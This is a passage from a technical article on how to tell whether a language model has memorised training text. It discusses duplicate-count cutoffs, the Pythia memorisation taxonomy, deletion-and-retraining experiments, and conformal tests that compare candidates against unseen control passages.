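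Unusual text, such as pages in capital letters, tables, and documents that mix languages, scored highest. News reports of particular events often scored fairly high, and templated pages scored low. In a collection of two million news articles, about 38,000 had at least one near-duplicate. Among these, articles with more near-duplicates tended to score lower (correlation −0.39).

If a document has ten near-duplicates and each has a one-in-four chance of being in a given model's training data, then about 94% of the models that did not train on the document itself trained on at least one near-duplicate ($1-0.75^{10}\approx 0.94$). Those models predict the document nearly as well as the models that trained on it, so the difference between the two groups is small. Both groups may still have memorised the text. A model may be able to recite the MIT licence perfectly, even though removing one of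 the thousands of copies from its training data would change nothing.

Some documents, such as badly formatted pages, also scored low because they were so hard to predict that even the models trained on them did poorly. A rare text can therefore score low because it is either easy or hard for every model to predict. The highest scores occurred between these extremes.

The experiment shows that small models, with about 112 million parameters, can memorise a document that occurs only once in the dataset. But the models made 60 passes through their data, so each one trained on every document in its subset at least 60 times. That is closer to Hubble's texts with 64 copies than to its texts with one.

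Zhang and colleagues used the same method to study how much one training document affects a model's predictions of another text, including text a model had written. They examined 24,576 outputs of Grover, a news-writing model, and found few that depended strongly on any single document. When many similar documents existed, each had only a small influence. This supports caution about tracing an output to the one document that matches it exactly. However, the researchers covered only part of Grover's training data and could have missed some sources.

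### Weighing the two effects

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the low prior chance that a model memorised a rare text with the difficulty of explaining the output in any other way. Let $M$ mean that the model memorised a particular span, and $O$ that it output the span during a test. Then

$$\frac{\Pr(M\mid O)}{\Pr(\text{not }M\mid O)}=\frac{\Pr(M)}{\Pr(\text{not }M)}\times\frac{\Pr(O\mid M)}{\Pr(O\mid \text{not }M)}$$

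The left side is the odds that the model memorised the text, given the output. The right side multiplies the odds before seeing the output by how many times more likely the output is if the model memorised the text than if it did not. The odds before seeing the output are higher when the text is repeated more often in the training data.

The numbers in the next table are invented. In every row, a model that memorised the span has a 0.1 chance of producing it during the test.

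| Span | Chance of memorisation beforehand | Chance of output without memorisation | Odds of memorisation after the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens, seen once | 0.001 | $10^{-9}$ | about 100,000 to 1 |
| 50 tokens, seen 1,000 times | 0.5 | $10^{-4}$ | 1,000 to 1 |
| 8 tokens, seen once | 0.001 | $10^{-3}$ | about 1 to 10 |
| 50 tokens from a template, seen once | 0.001 | $10^{-2}$ | about 1 to 100 |

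Suppose there are a million spans of each kind. Of the million ordinary 50-token spans seen once, the model memorised 1,000 and produces 100 of those. It has a one in a billion chance of producing any given span it did not memorise, so it will almost certainly produce none of the other 999,000. If the model produces a span of this kind, it therefore almost certainly memorised that span, even though it memorised only one in a thousand.

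Among a million 8-token spans that each appear once in the training data, the model has again memorised 1,000 and produces 100 of them. It also produces about 999 of the spans it did not memorise, because short phrases are easy to produce by chance. Only about one in eleven of the matches therefore reflects memorisation, even though every matched span has a count of one.

The model memorised half of the million spans that appeared 1,000 times in its training data. It produces 50,000 of the memorised spans and 50 of the others, so these matches are excellent evidence of memorisation. A rule that discards any span with more than five copies would remove all of them.

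In this example, the long rare span is stronger evidence of memorisation than the long common one, as the inference from rarity predicts. But this result depends on how improbable the rare span is. Its prior odds of memorisation are 1,000 times lower, so it must also be 1,000 times less likely to appear without memorisation to be equally strong evidence. The common span's chance of appearing without memorisation is $10^{-4}$, so the break-even chance for the rare span is $10^{-7}$. If the rare span's chance were $10^{-6}$, its odds of memorisation would fall to 100 to 1, and the common match would be the better evidence.

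The conclusion for the long rare span holds even if the prior is very low. If the model memorised only one in 100,000 such spans, the odds would still be about 1,000:1. The common span's odds depend more on how the developer trained the model. Suppose a method like Goldfish loss reduced the prior chance that the span was memorised from 0.5 to 0.002, about the share of test passages that Apertus largely reproduced. The odds would then fall from 1,000:1 to about 2:1, even though the text, the count and the output were the same.

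Measured rates can also show the effect of a low prior. Kandpal and colleagues found that about one in 1,000 of the 100-character spans their model wrote was in its training data. They tested whether a score based on a smaller reference model could identify these spans without a search of the corpus. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of new spans, the score correctly flagged about 60% of the copied spans that had many duplicates in training, but only 10% of those that occurred once. A million spans would include about 1,000 copied ones, and the score would wrongly flag about 1,000 new ones. If all the copied spans had many duplicates, it would correctly flag about 600, and most of its flags would still be wrong. If they all occurred only once, it would correctly flag about 100, and about ten in every eleven flags would be wrong.

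### What the count stands in for

The first, third and fourth rows of the invented table have the same count and the same prior, but their odds range from 100,000 to 1 in favour of memorisation to 100 to 1 against it. The whole difference comes from the chance that the model would have produced the span without memorising it. The inference from rarity depends on how small that chance is, and the count is only a rough guide to it.

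A string that occurs only once can still be predictable, because a template like the one in the fourth row can generate any number of predictable strings that each occur once. Common strings are often predictable too, since people repeat greetings, slogans and legal formulas, which models predict easily.

The count is better suited to estimating how likely the model was to memorise the text. The Reddit links show that how many times the text appeared during training matters more for this than how many documents contain it, and near-duplicates should count as appearances. Even a perfect estimate would give only the prior odds that the model memorised the text.

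Testing a model that never trained on a text measures how predictable the text is more directly than the count does. GPT-2 roughly served as such a model in the 2022 tests. If GPT-2 can complete a number sequence that it never trained on, GPT-Neo's success with the same sequence is weak evidence of memorisation, whether the sequence occurs in two documents or in 900.

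## Discarding common text and what is lost

Much of the training text that models reproduce, such as licences, menus and code templates, is of little interest. Researchers can filter it out with a count cutoff, keeping only matches that occur no more than a chosen number of times and discarding the rest as boilerplate. The usual motive is to exclude what the GPT-2 researchers called "trivial memorization". But a model that reproduces a licence has still memorised it, and a match that occurs only once can be just as trivial.

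### Where count cutoffs come from

Programming teachers have used Moss (Measure of Software Similarity) since the 1990s to look for copied homework. It compares students' programs and highlights passages they share. Its developers explain in the comments of its submission script that Moss ignores any passage found in more than $N$ programs, where $N$ is 10 by default. With $N=2$, it reports only passages that appear in exactly two programs. The developers suggest setting $N$ to 3 or 4 for the short exercises at the start of a course, when many honest solutions look alike.

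The reason is that students probably have a legitimate source for a passage that many of them share. The University of Waterloo's *Basics of Running Moss* repeats this explanation for its own teachers. If 40 out of 100 students hand in the same ten lines, they may all have taken them from a lecture. Two students who share an odd passage are more likely to have copied. At its default setting, however, the rule would miss a group of 11 who passed round one solution.

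Moss's developers don't treat a rare match as proof either. *A System for Detecting Software Similarity*, Moss's own introduction, calls it a misuse to rely on the similarity scores alone, since the program cannot establish why two pieces of code are alike. Both students may innocently have used the same public library, for example, according to a guide to results reproduced by PlagCheck, a tool for storing Moss reports.

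OpenAI also used a threshold of 10 when it prepared the training data for GPT-3, its 2020 model. It wanted to remove passages that overlapped with the benchmarks it would use to test the model, because training on the questions might inflate the model's scores. It searched for runs of 13 words that occurred in both the training data and the benchmarks, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and deleted each run from the training data along with the text around it. But it kept runs that appeared in more than 10 training documents. Most of these were stock phrases, legal boilerplate and similar text that OpenAI wanted the model to learn.

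That cutoff was part of the rule for deleting text before training and was not applied to a model's output. Its drawback was that a benchmark question copied by 11 websites would stay in the training data.

Neither cutoff was based on measurements of memorisation, and the reasoning behind Moss's rule does not apply to language models. A student whose code matches that of 40 classmates may never have seen theirs, so the high count supports an innocent explanation. But a model that writes out a common licence has almost certainly trained on many copies of it. Those copies are the most likely reason it memorised the licence, so the high count does not suggest an explanation other than memorisation.

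### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) used a small cutoff to sort memorised text instead of discarding it. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on a deduplicated version of The Pile. They counted a sequence as memorised if a model given its first 32 tokens produced the next 32 exactly, and took all such sequences from a public list.

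"Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect" calls a memorised sequence *recitation* if its last 32 tokens occur more than five times in the training data. A less common sequence is *reconstruction* if it follows a simple template, such as a repeated phrase or numbers counting upwards ("181 182 183"). All other memorised sequences are *recollection*.

| Category | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
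| Recitation: more than five copies | 362,550 (88.1%) | 1,566,369 (83.7%) |
| Reconstruction: repeats or counts upwards | 30,430 (7.4%) | 55,114 (2.9%) |
| Recollection: neither | 18,468 (4.5%) | 249,733 (13.3%) |

*Memorised sequences in each category, from Prashanth and colleagues. The percentages follow from the counts; those printed in the paper for the largest model do not match them.*

Recollection grew fastest with model size, while reconstruction less than doubled. Based on the counts, reconstruction's share stayed at about 3% near the end of the largest model's training, so the sudden rise the paper describes there seems to be an artefact of the mismatched percentages.

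The researchers chose a cutoff of five copies after comparing the perplexity of memorised and unmemorised sequences. The two groups differed most among sequences with six copies, and hardly at all among those with very many. Cutoffs of one and ten generally gave no better predictions, though the comparison gives little reason to think five is special.

The factors associated with memorisation differed between the categories. Among sequences with few copies and no template, the models were more likely to memorise those with more copies and less likely to memorise those with rare tokens. So a model is less likely to memorise a rare text if it contains the unusual words that OLMoTrace's ranking favours.

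The researchers conclude that exposure beyond five copies has little effect on memorisation, because further copies hardly mattered among sequences that already had more than five. This is hard to reconcile with the GPT-Neo and Hubble experiments, where memorisation kept rising well past five copies. The researchers describe their model as linear, which may explain the difference. A linear model gives every additional copy the same weight, but the copy counts in their examples of recitation run from 7 to nearly 19,000. If memorisation rises by a similar amount each time the number of copies doubles, a straight line fitted across that range could easily miss the increase.

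A predictable ending was correlated with memorisation in all three categories. An unpredictable prompt was too, except in reconstruction. The researchers suggest that an unusual prompt often precedes only one ending in the corpus and so identifies it, while an ordinary prompt may begin a template. The finding about prompts needs some caution, because the paper's introduction gives the opposite result for recitation.

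To test the taxonomy, they trained a separate predictor of memorisation for each of the three categories. They compared these with a single predictor for all sequences, and with three predictors whose categories came from an automatic search for the best dividing lines. Their categories gave better predictions overall, but did poorly on recollection, where many of the sequences the predictor flagged were not memorised. The recollection category contains the sequences that remain after a researcher discards common and templated text. Even with the copy count, perplexity and other measured factors, the predictor could not reliably identify which of these sequences a model had memorised.

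The recollection category also includes text that may not belong there. Many of its English examples are legal passages or Bible verses, which the researchers suspect are slight variants of common text. Much of its code follows templates that their two tests missed. One snippet defines a series of nearly identical functions numbered 5, 6 and so on, which a model could continue without having memorised that file.

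### What a cutoff removes

A cutoff of five would discard 84% of the sequences that the largest Pythia model memorised, even though its developers had already deduplicated the training data. Some of these sequences may be predictable enough for a model to complete without memorising them. But much of the English text among them is licences, liturgy and website boilerplate, and a general knowledge of English isn't enough to work out the exact wording of a licence.

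Barmina and colleagues found a similar concentration when they gave the Comma model the first 50 tokens of each of 1,000 training documents. The opening and the next 50 tokens occurred together ten or more times in the training data for only 26 documents. Comma reproduced those next 50 tokens in 48.5% of attempts for these 26 documents, compared with 0.9% when the passage occurred once. Discarding the 26 documents as too common would therefore remove nearly 60% of all Comma's correct continuations.

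The same study introduces PropMe, which compares how much training text a model reproduces when someone tries to extract it and when nobody does. In one setting, the models generated text from only the marker that starts a document. The table gives the share of outputs that contained a match of at least 50 tokens.

| Model and training data | Training prefix | No prompt | No prompt, under 10 copies | No prompt, one copy |
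|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 13.6% | 17.7% | 12.0% | 6.6% |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 11.4% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 10.1% | 11.0% | 9.7% | 4.6% |
| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | 9.0% | 41.4% | 30.0% | 0.4% |

*From Barmina and colleagues. The last two columns include only matches whose first 50 tokens occur that often in the training data, counting occurrences.*

In three of the four combinations, writing freely produced long matches about as often as continuing a real document, or more often. The exception is DFM Decoder on Common Pile. DFM Decoder is Comma trained further, mostly on Danish text. Without a prompt it mostly writes Danish, so its output seldom matches an English corpus.

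Most of the long matches were boilerplate. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 sort 100 matched outputs from each setting, favouring the longest matches, and then checked its labels. For OLMo 3 without a prompt, 72 of the 100 were code. Comma's matches were mostly licences and code, and DFM Decoder's Danish matches were largely formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers, such as auction announcements.

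A strict cutoff would reverse the comparison between two of these models. Without a cutoff, OLMo 3 produced long matches more than twice as often as Comma. If the researchers had kept only matches with one copy, the rate would have been 0.4% for OLMo 3 and 6.6% for Comma, and OLMo 3 would have looked much less prone to reproducing its training data. The difference comes largely from the near-duplicates in Dolma 3, which leave hardly any long matches with only one copy.

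A cutoff that discards common text can remove memorised passages along with boilerplate. If someone publishes a private medical record and 11 other sites copy it, a cutoff of 10 copies discards the record, even though the copying made a model more likely to memorise it. The clear cases of recall in the Apertus models all came from famous works, so a low cutoff would probably have removed them all.

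### What a cutoff lets through

Boilerplate also gets past cutoffs. If a company puts its own name into a standard licence, a span that includes the name may have a count of one.

The Pythia figures show how many of the remaining matches can be text of this kind. Every example of reconstruction in the paper has four copies or fewer, so a template with more than five copies seems to count as recitation. If so, discarding text with more than five copies leaves only reconstruction and recollection. Sequences that only repeat or count upwards, such as lists of numbers, make up 3% of everything the largest model memorised but 18% of what is left after the cutoff. For the smallest model, they rise from 7% to 62%.

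Three quarters of OLMo 3's outputs with long matches still qualify when only matches with fewer than ten copies count, even though most of the matches the researchers inspected were code. Removing code by its appearance had a much larger effect. It removed 82% of the model's unprompted outputs, and 8.7% of the rest contained a long match. A cutoff of ten copies is therefore a poor filter for boilerplate in this corpus.

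The result also depends on how much of a match researchers look up. For half of the Comma outputs with long matches, the longest match occurred only once when the researchers looked up all of it, compared with 18% when they looked up only its first 50 tokens. A cutoff of one occurrence would therefore keep far more matches if researchers counted whole matches.

It is common for a string to occur only once. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003), which describes the method behind Moss, reports a survey of 20,000 webpages. Of the different 50-character strings that the method sampled, 82% occurred once and another 14% occurred twice. The most common strings were menus, legal disclaimers and meaningless repetitions, so a high count seems a good sign of boilerplate. But nearly every string was rare, so the survey gives no reason to think that the strings left after discarding the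 common ones are distinctive.

### Five texts under three cutoffs

The counts in the next table are invented. A cutoff of 10 keeps a match with a count of 10 or less.

| Text | Documents | Occurrences | Cutoff of 1 | Cutoff of 10 | Cutoff of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard software licence | 50,000 | 60,000 | discarded | discarded | discarded |
| The same licence with a company's name inserted | 1 | 1 | kept | kept | kept |
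| Private record on 12 mirror sites | 12 | 12 | discarded | discarded | kept |
| Random ID repeated in one document | 1 | 40 | kept by documents, discarded by occurrences | kept by documents, discarded by occurrences | kept |
| Famous quotation | 8,000 | 9,500 | discarded | discarded | discarded |

Only the altered licence survives every cutoff under both ways of counting, and it is probably the least interesting of the five texts. Counting occurrences with a cutoff of 10 would discard the random ID, which is the best evidence of memorisation.

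No cutoff can fix this. Any cutoff high enough to keep the private record, which has 12 copies, also keeps the altered licence, which has fewer. Raising the cutoff to 1,000 keeps the record but still discards the quotation.

### Grouping copies and labelling boilerplate

Grouping near-duplicates before counting would reorder the five texts. The altered licence would share the standard one's count of about 50,000. The 12 mirror pages could count as one source because they all copied the same page. A cutoff of 10 would then keep the record and the random ID and discard both licences, but it would still lose the quotation.

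Sorokina, Gehrke and colleagues used a rule of this kind when they searched 284,834 scientific articles for plagiarism. They treated a run of seven words as common only if it appeared in at least four articles that shared no authors, so one research group could not make a phrase common by reusing it. In their results, "it is easy to see that is" (the search had removed the mathematical symbols) occurred in 2,974 articles, and "operated by the association of universities for" in 2,900. But the researchers counted 1,452 authors for the first phrase and only 396 for the second, presumably because the same astronomers kept acknowledging the same observatories.

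After further filtering, 677 pairs of articles remained. The researchers checked the first 20 by hand and judged 16 to be clear plagiarism. In one of the other four pairs, both articles quoted the same text by Einstein. Even a well-known writer's words can be rare in a specialised corpus, and too few other authors in this collection had quoted the passage for the rule to treat it as common.

In privacy research, grouping texts by overall similarity could cause private details to be discarded. Two patients' records on the same hospital form might share 95% of their words and differ only in the names, dates and diagnoses, so a program could group thousands of such records and mark them as boilerplate. To avoid this, the researcher would need to separate the form from the entries before grouping.

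Labelling boilerplate by its content avoids relying on the count. Moss lets a teacher supply a "base file" containing the code that students received with the assignment, and ignores matches to it. One example in the Moss script combines a base file with a cutoff of a million, which effectively disables the cutoff. Schleimer and colleagues explain that the program takes fingerprints of short strings in the base file and discards any match to them. Because the strings are short, changing a name affects only those around it. The method would therefore remove nearly all of the altered licence and leave the part with the company's name, which is too short to be evidence of anything.

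A base file works only for boilerplate that someone thought to include. For less predictable cases, researchers now use language models as judges. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether models reproduce code that its owner might want to protect. They had a Llama model pick out functions with meaningful logic, such as fixed business rules, and collected up to 5,000 from each dataset, regardless of how often they occurred.

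A model can reproduce text that passed a content filter without having memorised it. OLMo 3 reproduced 1.6% of one set of Python functions that had passed the filter almost word for word. A version saved before the model trained on that set reproduced 1.2%. Meeus and colleagues think this version either had trained on nearly identical code or could predict the functions from their context.

Researchers can also keep every match and report the results in bands by count, as the PropMe table does. Readers can then see how a cutoff would change the total, and apply one if they want. Researchers need to state whether the counts refer to documents or occurrences, and whether the search covered the whole match or a fixed part of it. Reporting the content labels within each band would show whether the rare matches are templates or something more distinctive.

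### Choosing a rule for the purpose

In a privacy audit, a count cutoff would hide some of the most serious cases. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that auditors focus on recollection, because a model that repeats personal information after only a few exposures is especially concerning. But the private record on 12 sites would count as recitation. It seems safer to search all matches, whatever their counts, for names, phone numbers, identifiers and other personal details. Auditors could then use the number of independent sources to decide what to read first, since a phone number with one source is more likely to be private than one that thousands of companies list on their contact pages.

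In a copyright claim, a cutoff based on duplicate counts would remove much of the text the claimant cares about. Prashanth and colleagues note that the most relevant text may be highly duplicated, such as frequently quoted passages from a popular book. The claimant can instead remove material by content, such as the publisher's standard notices and quotations from other works. Duplicate counts are still useful if the dispute is about whether the developer trained on the book itself. A model could have learned a famous opening line from reviews, so long matches from pages that nobody quotes are better evidence that the complete book was in the training data.

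Estimating how much a model memorised doesn't require a cutoff. A cutoff of five would reduce the total for the largest Pythia model by 84% without any change in the model. Researchers can instead count each distinct sequence once, as Nasr and colleagues did, and report the templates separately.

Choosing a cutoff is harder in a study of how a network stores memorised text. Such a study compares the model's internal activity when it recites a memorised sequence with its activity when it processes other text. If all the memorised sequences are licences and the rest are ordinary prose, any difference may reflect how familiar or repetitive the text is. A low cutoff would remove most licences but leave many templates in the sample, and the model may continue those without recalling any particular document.

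A better design would remove the templates and take similar numbers of memorised sequences from several ranges of copy count. It would then pair each one with an unmemorised sequence that has a similar count and is about as predictable. This would show whether the model handles a sequence with three copies the same way as one with three thousand, which a study that discarded either group could not test. For studying how memorising examples turns into learning a general pattern, the templates should stay in, because Prashanth and colleagues consider reconstruction the most useful category for that question.

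Researchers who have two saved versions of a model, one from later in training, can also select sequences by comparing what each version reproduces. Meeus and colleagues looked for code functions that the later version reproduced and the earlier one did not, which removes much of the text that any competent model could predict. The method can miss memorised text if the earlier version had already been trained on it. Some of their code came from a collection that the developers of OLMo 3 had used in both stages of training, so for that code the comparison detects only what the model memorised in the second stage.

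## Checking against text the model cannot have seen

Researchers can measure how predictable a kind of text is by running the same extraction procedure on examples the model cannot have trained on, such as pages written after the developer collected the training data. If the model reproduces the new pages as often as the old ones, reproducing an old page is no evidence of memorisation, however rare that page is. If it reproduces the old pages far more often, memorisation is the likely reason.

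### Other ways to produce training text

A model can produce a training passage word for word without having memorised it. Liu and colleagues published many examples from their 2025 deletion experiment, in samples of text that their retrained model could still complete.

Some of the samples follow an obvious pattern, so the model could continue them without having memorised anything from the page. Given the ten times table up to the start of the third line, it continued to "10 x 7 = 70". It also continued alphabets, numbered exam questions and calendars.

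In other samples, the model filled in a template. One page gives the total area of Wampsville, New York, as 1.0 square miles. The model added the conversion to 2.6 square kilometres and then gave the land area, which is the same as the total area. Many pages about American towns have this layout, so the model needed only the layout, a common conversion and the first figure.

A model can also copy from its prompt, even when the prompt is the true beginning of a document. One website prints the title of each slide presentation, then the words "Presentation transcript", then the title again. If the prompt ends after the first title, the model can produce a match by repeating it. The title of a school project may appear on only one page, so the match would look long and rare.

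General knowledge can have the same effect. The model continued a numbered list of US presidents with the correct names and dates, which it could have learned from any of many pages.

Asking a model to repeat text is the extreme case of copying. In the "repeat after me" test by Cooper and colleagues, OLMo 2 32B Instruct reproduced 70.1% of the passages from its training data and 70.6% of the passages that were not in it.

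Copying is harder to notice when a program writes the prompt. In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed treating a text as memorised if a computer search can find a prompt, shorter than the text, that makes the model output it. Cooper and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B with a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". They found a 14-token gibberish prompt for the 17-token line, but they also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training. The second prompt contained several words of the remark. In both cases, they accepted an average probability of 90% per token, whereas the original test required an exact output, so the chance of getting the whole remark could be as low as 9%. Success with this method therefore doesn't show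 that Llama memorised Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

### Deleting the text and training again

For the deletion experiment, Liu and colleagues trained models of four sizes, up to 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for 151,598 sequences.

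Next, they deleted these sequences from the training data, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test. In the mildest version they deleted only exact copies. In stricter versions they deleted any 50-token stretch of the corpus that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with one of the sequences.

| What the researchers deleted | Training tokens left | Sequences the new model still completed |
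|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| Stretches sharing 20 tokens in a row | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| Stretches sharing 10 tokens in a row | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| Stretches sharing 5 tokens in a row | 69.1% | 1.1% |

*Results for the model with 1.6 billion parameters, from Liu and colleagues.*

Deleting little more than half a percent of the corpus produced the largest fall, from 40.1% to 8.0%. Most of the completions that survived the exact deletion must therefore have depended on close variants of the deleted text. One example is the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which many pages quote with small differences in punctuation or wording. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the exact-deletion experiment on a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Many of the memorised sequences found in that experiment were licences and other boilerplate, which tend to exist in many versions.

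After the strictest deletion, nearly all the samples were lists, repetitions and counting. Three further checks supported this finding. As the deletions became stricter, the original GPT-2 and a model trained on different web pages could complete a growing share of the surviving sequences, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged more of them to be simple patterns. Liu and colleagues found no case in which the model had composed a distinctive passage itself.

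They also ran the experiment in reverse, making models reproduce a text whose exact wording never appeared in training. They took new texts of about 1,000 characters and made up to 2,000 corrupted copies of each. In one version they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones, choosing different tokens for each copy. After a few steps of fine-tuning on the copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the original word for word. Searching the copies for any 50-token stretch of the original would find no exact match, although such data is unlikely to arise by accident.

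### Ranking a passage among controls

Retraining a large model to check a match is far too expensive, so Cooper and colleagues compare the passage with controls, which are passages of the same kind that were not in the training data. They run the same extraction procedure on all the passages and score each one, usually by the probability that the model completes it from its true opening.

The comparison works by rank. For a candidate passage $s$ and controls $W_1,\dots,W_N$, the researcher calculates

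$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+|\{i:\mathrm{score}(W_i)\ge \mathrm{score}(s)\}|}{N+1}$$

This is a conformal p-value, which is based on how a new observation ranks among comparable ones. The numerator is the candidate's rank, with every tie counted against it. A small p-value means that hardly any controls scored as high as the candidate.

The researcher chooses an acceptable error rate $\alpha$ before seeing any scores, and concludes that the model memorised the candidate if $\hat p(s)\le\alpha$. This is the same as requiring the candidate to score strictly higher than the $K$-th highest control, where

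$$K=\lfloor \alpha(N+1)\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down.

With 999 controls and an error rate of 1%, $K$ is $0.01\times1000=10$, so the candidate must score higher than the tenth-highest control. If nine controls score at least as high as the candidate, its p-value is $10/1000$, or exactly 1%, and it passes. A tie with the tenth-highest control fails because at least ten controls then score at least as high, which makes the p-value 1.1% or more.

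If the model had never seen the candidate, and the researcher had picked it in the same way as the controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. A candidate passes only if it ranks in the top ten, so the false positive rate is 1%. Ties can only lower this rate. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or how the model works.

The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 98 controls, even a candidate that ranks above them all has a p-value of 1/99, just over 1%, so no candidate can pass at the 1% level. The guaranteed error rate is an average over the sets of controls a researcher might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true error rate of the resulting threshold would fall between about 0.03% and 0.2% for 95% of such sets.

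This procedure needs no special rule against prompts that give the answer away. If a prompt asks the model to repeat a passage, the controls score as high as the candidates, so the threshold rises and no candidate passes.

### Results on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between 2021 and the end of 2023. These passages were members, meaning they were in the training data. The controls were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2024. The researchers gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and tested whether it could produce the next 10 or the next 50.

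| | 10-token endings | 50-token endings |
|---|---|---|
| Members reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability that a member must exceed at a 0.1% error rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Members above that probability, less the error rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

*Results for OLMo 2 32B, from Cooper and colleagues. The last two rows use the probability of each ending when the model samples from its 40 most likely tokens.*

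The floor is the number of controls that the model reproduced, plus one, divided by 5,001. For ten-token endings, a researcher who tested only the members would have attributed the full 7.54% to memorisation. The two groups hardly differ with one-token endings, which the model reproduced for 65% of members and 58% of controls. A short match is therefore weak evidence that the model memorised any particular ending, and the comparison doesn't show which of the reproduced endings it had memorised.

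For 50-token endings, the floor of 0.04% comes from a single control, which turned out to contain text from before 2024. The true floor may therefore be lower, which supports the usual 50-token minimum, at least for encyclopedia articles.

The last two rows of the table show more than twice as much evidence of memorisation for long endings as for short ones, even though greedy decoding reproduced about ten times as many short endings. Some unseen ten-token endings are so predictable that the threshold has to be 95%, so a memorised ending with a probability of 60% isn't counted. Hardly any unseen 50-token ending has a probability above one in 100,000, so the threshold can be far lower and much weaker memorisation can be detected.

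Controls also help when comparing models of different sizes. Larger models usually complete more training text, but they also predict unseen text better. Cooper and colleagues used the same controls to set a separate threshold for each size of OLMo 2. At a 1% error rate, the share of 50-token endings attributable to memorisation was 7.6% for the model with 7 billion parameters, 9.1% for 13 billion and 11.4% for 32 billion. Better prediction alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. At a stricter error rate of 0.1%, the two larger models were level.

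### Whole books

A researcher who wants to know how much of a particular novel a model memorised has no population to sample from. When Cooper and colleagues compared four books with later ones by the same authors, they therefore scored every 50-token stretch of both books in each pair. They set the threshold at the highest score in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

| Book in the training data | Later book by the same author | Threshold | Share of the book above it |
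|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | $10^{-21}$ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | $10^{-27}$ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | $10^{-24}$ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | $10^{-24}$ | a single 50-token stretch |

*Results for Llama 3.1 70B, from Cooper and colleagues.*

*Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, was in the same pirated collection as the other three, yet its scores look just like those of a book the model had never seen. A complete book can therefore be in the training data without this procedure detecting memorisation.

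These thresholds have no known error rate. The stretches overlap heavily, so the thousands of scores from one novel are not independent controls, and another novel might contain a more predictable sentence. But the results for the first three books don't depend on narrow margins. When the researchers required scores 100,000 times higher than each threshold, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 46.4% of *The Hunger Games* and 28.4% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* still passed.

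Most of this text is unlikely to come out in practice. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ. Cooper and colleagues therefore now call text extractably memorised only if it scores above the threshold set by matched controls and the model is almost certain to output it within a realistic number of queries.

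What counts as realistic depends partly on the method. A beam search that uses about as much computation as 20 samples recovered passages, covering 1.8% of the book, that ordinary sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000 attempts. The second condition therefore covers any method that uses a comparable amount of computation.

A rare match in a model's output usually partly meets the second condition, because the model has already produced the text at least once. The match is not evidence about the first condition, because nobody has checked how easily the model produces similar text it never saw.

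### Where the comparison can go wrong

Text published after a model's training may still contain older text. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven", which Llama has almost certainly memorised. Leaving in a single famous stanza could push the threshold close to 1 and hide nearly all the memorisation in *The Hunger Games*. Cooper and colleagues had Claude search the web for the sources of high-scoring passages in the later books, and removed quotations only after a person had checked them. They did not remove quotations from the books under test, so some of the coverage may be text that Llama learned elsewhere.

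In the Wikipedia experiment, 12 of the 5,000 controls contained older text. At the strictest error rate, 0.02%, removing those 12 raised the measured rate of memorisation from 0.44% to 3.06%. Contaminated controls make researchers underestimate memorisation.

If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates would be without memorisation, the threshold will be too low and unmemorised text can pass. A gap in dates could easily cause this. An article about a 2024 election contains names and results that the model could not have learned, whereas dozens of other pages in the training data may repeat the facts in an article about a 2022 election. The model would then predict the older article better even if it had memorised none of its sentences. For the novels, Cooper and colleagues reduced this problem by using books from the same series in two of the four pairs. Some texts have no good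 match. There are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so researchers would have to use other detective fiction and say so.

Even a well-matched set of controls gives an error rate only for the mixture of text it contains. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the controls are templated pages, and that 5% of unseen templated pages pass the threshold while no other unseen pages do. The overall error rate is $0.02\times0.05$, or 0.1%. But if the researcher can see that a candidate is a templated page, the error rate for that candidate is 5%, 50 times higher. The stock-options articles that *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* describes would therefore need controls from the same template, such as articles that the website generated later.

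Testing many candidates creates a further problem, because the error rate applies to each one separately. To limit the chance of even one false claim among $J$ candidates to $\delta$, a researcher can test each candidate at an error rate of $\delta/J$. Since $N$ controls cannot support a rate below $1/(N+1)$, this requires

$$N\ge \frac{J}{\delta}-1$$

With 5,000 candidates and a 5% chance of any mistake, that means 99,999 controls.

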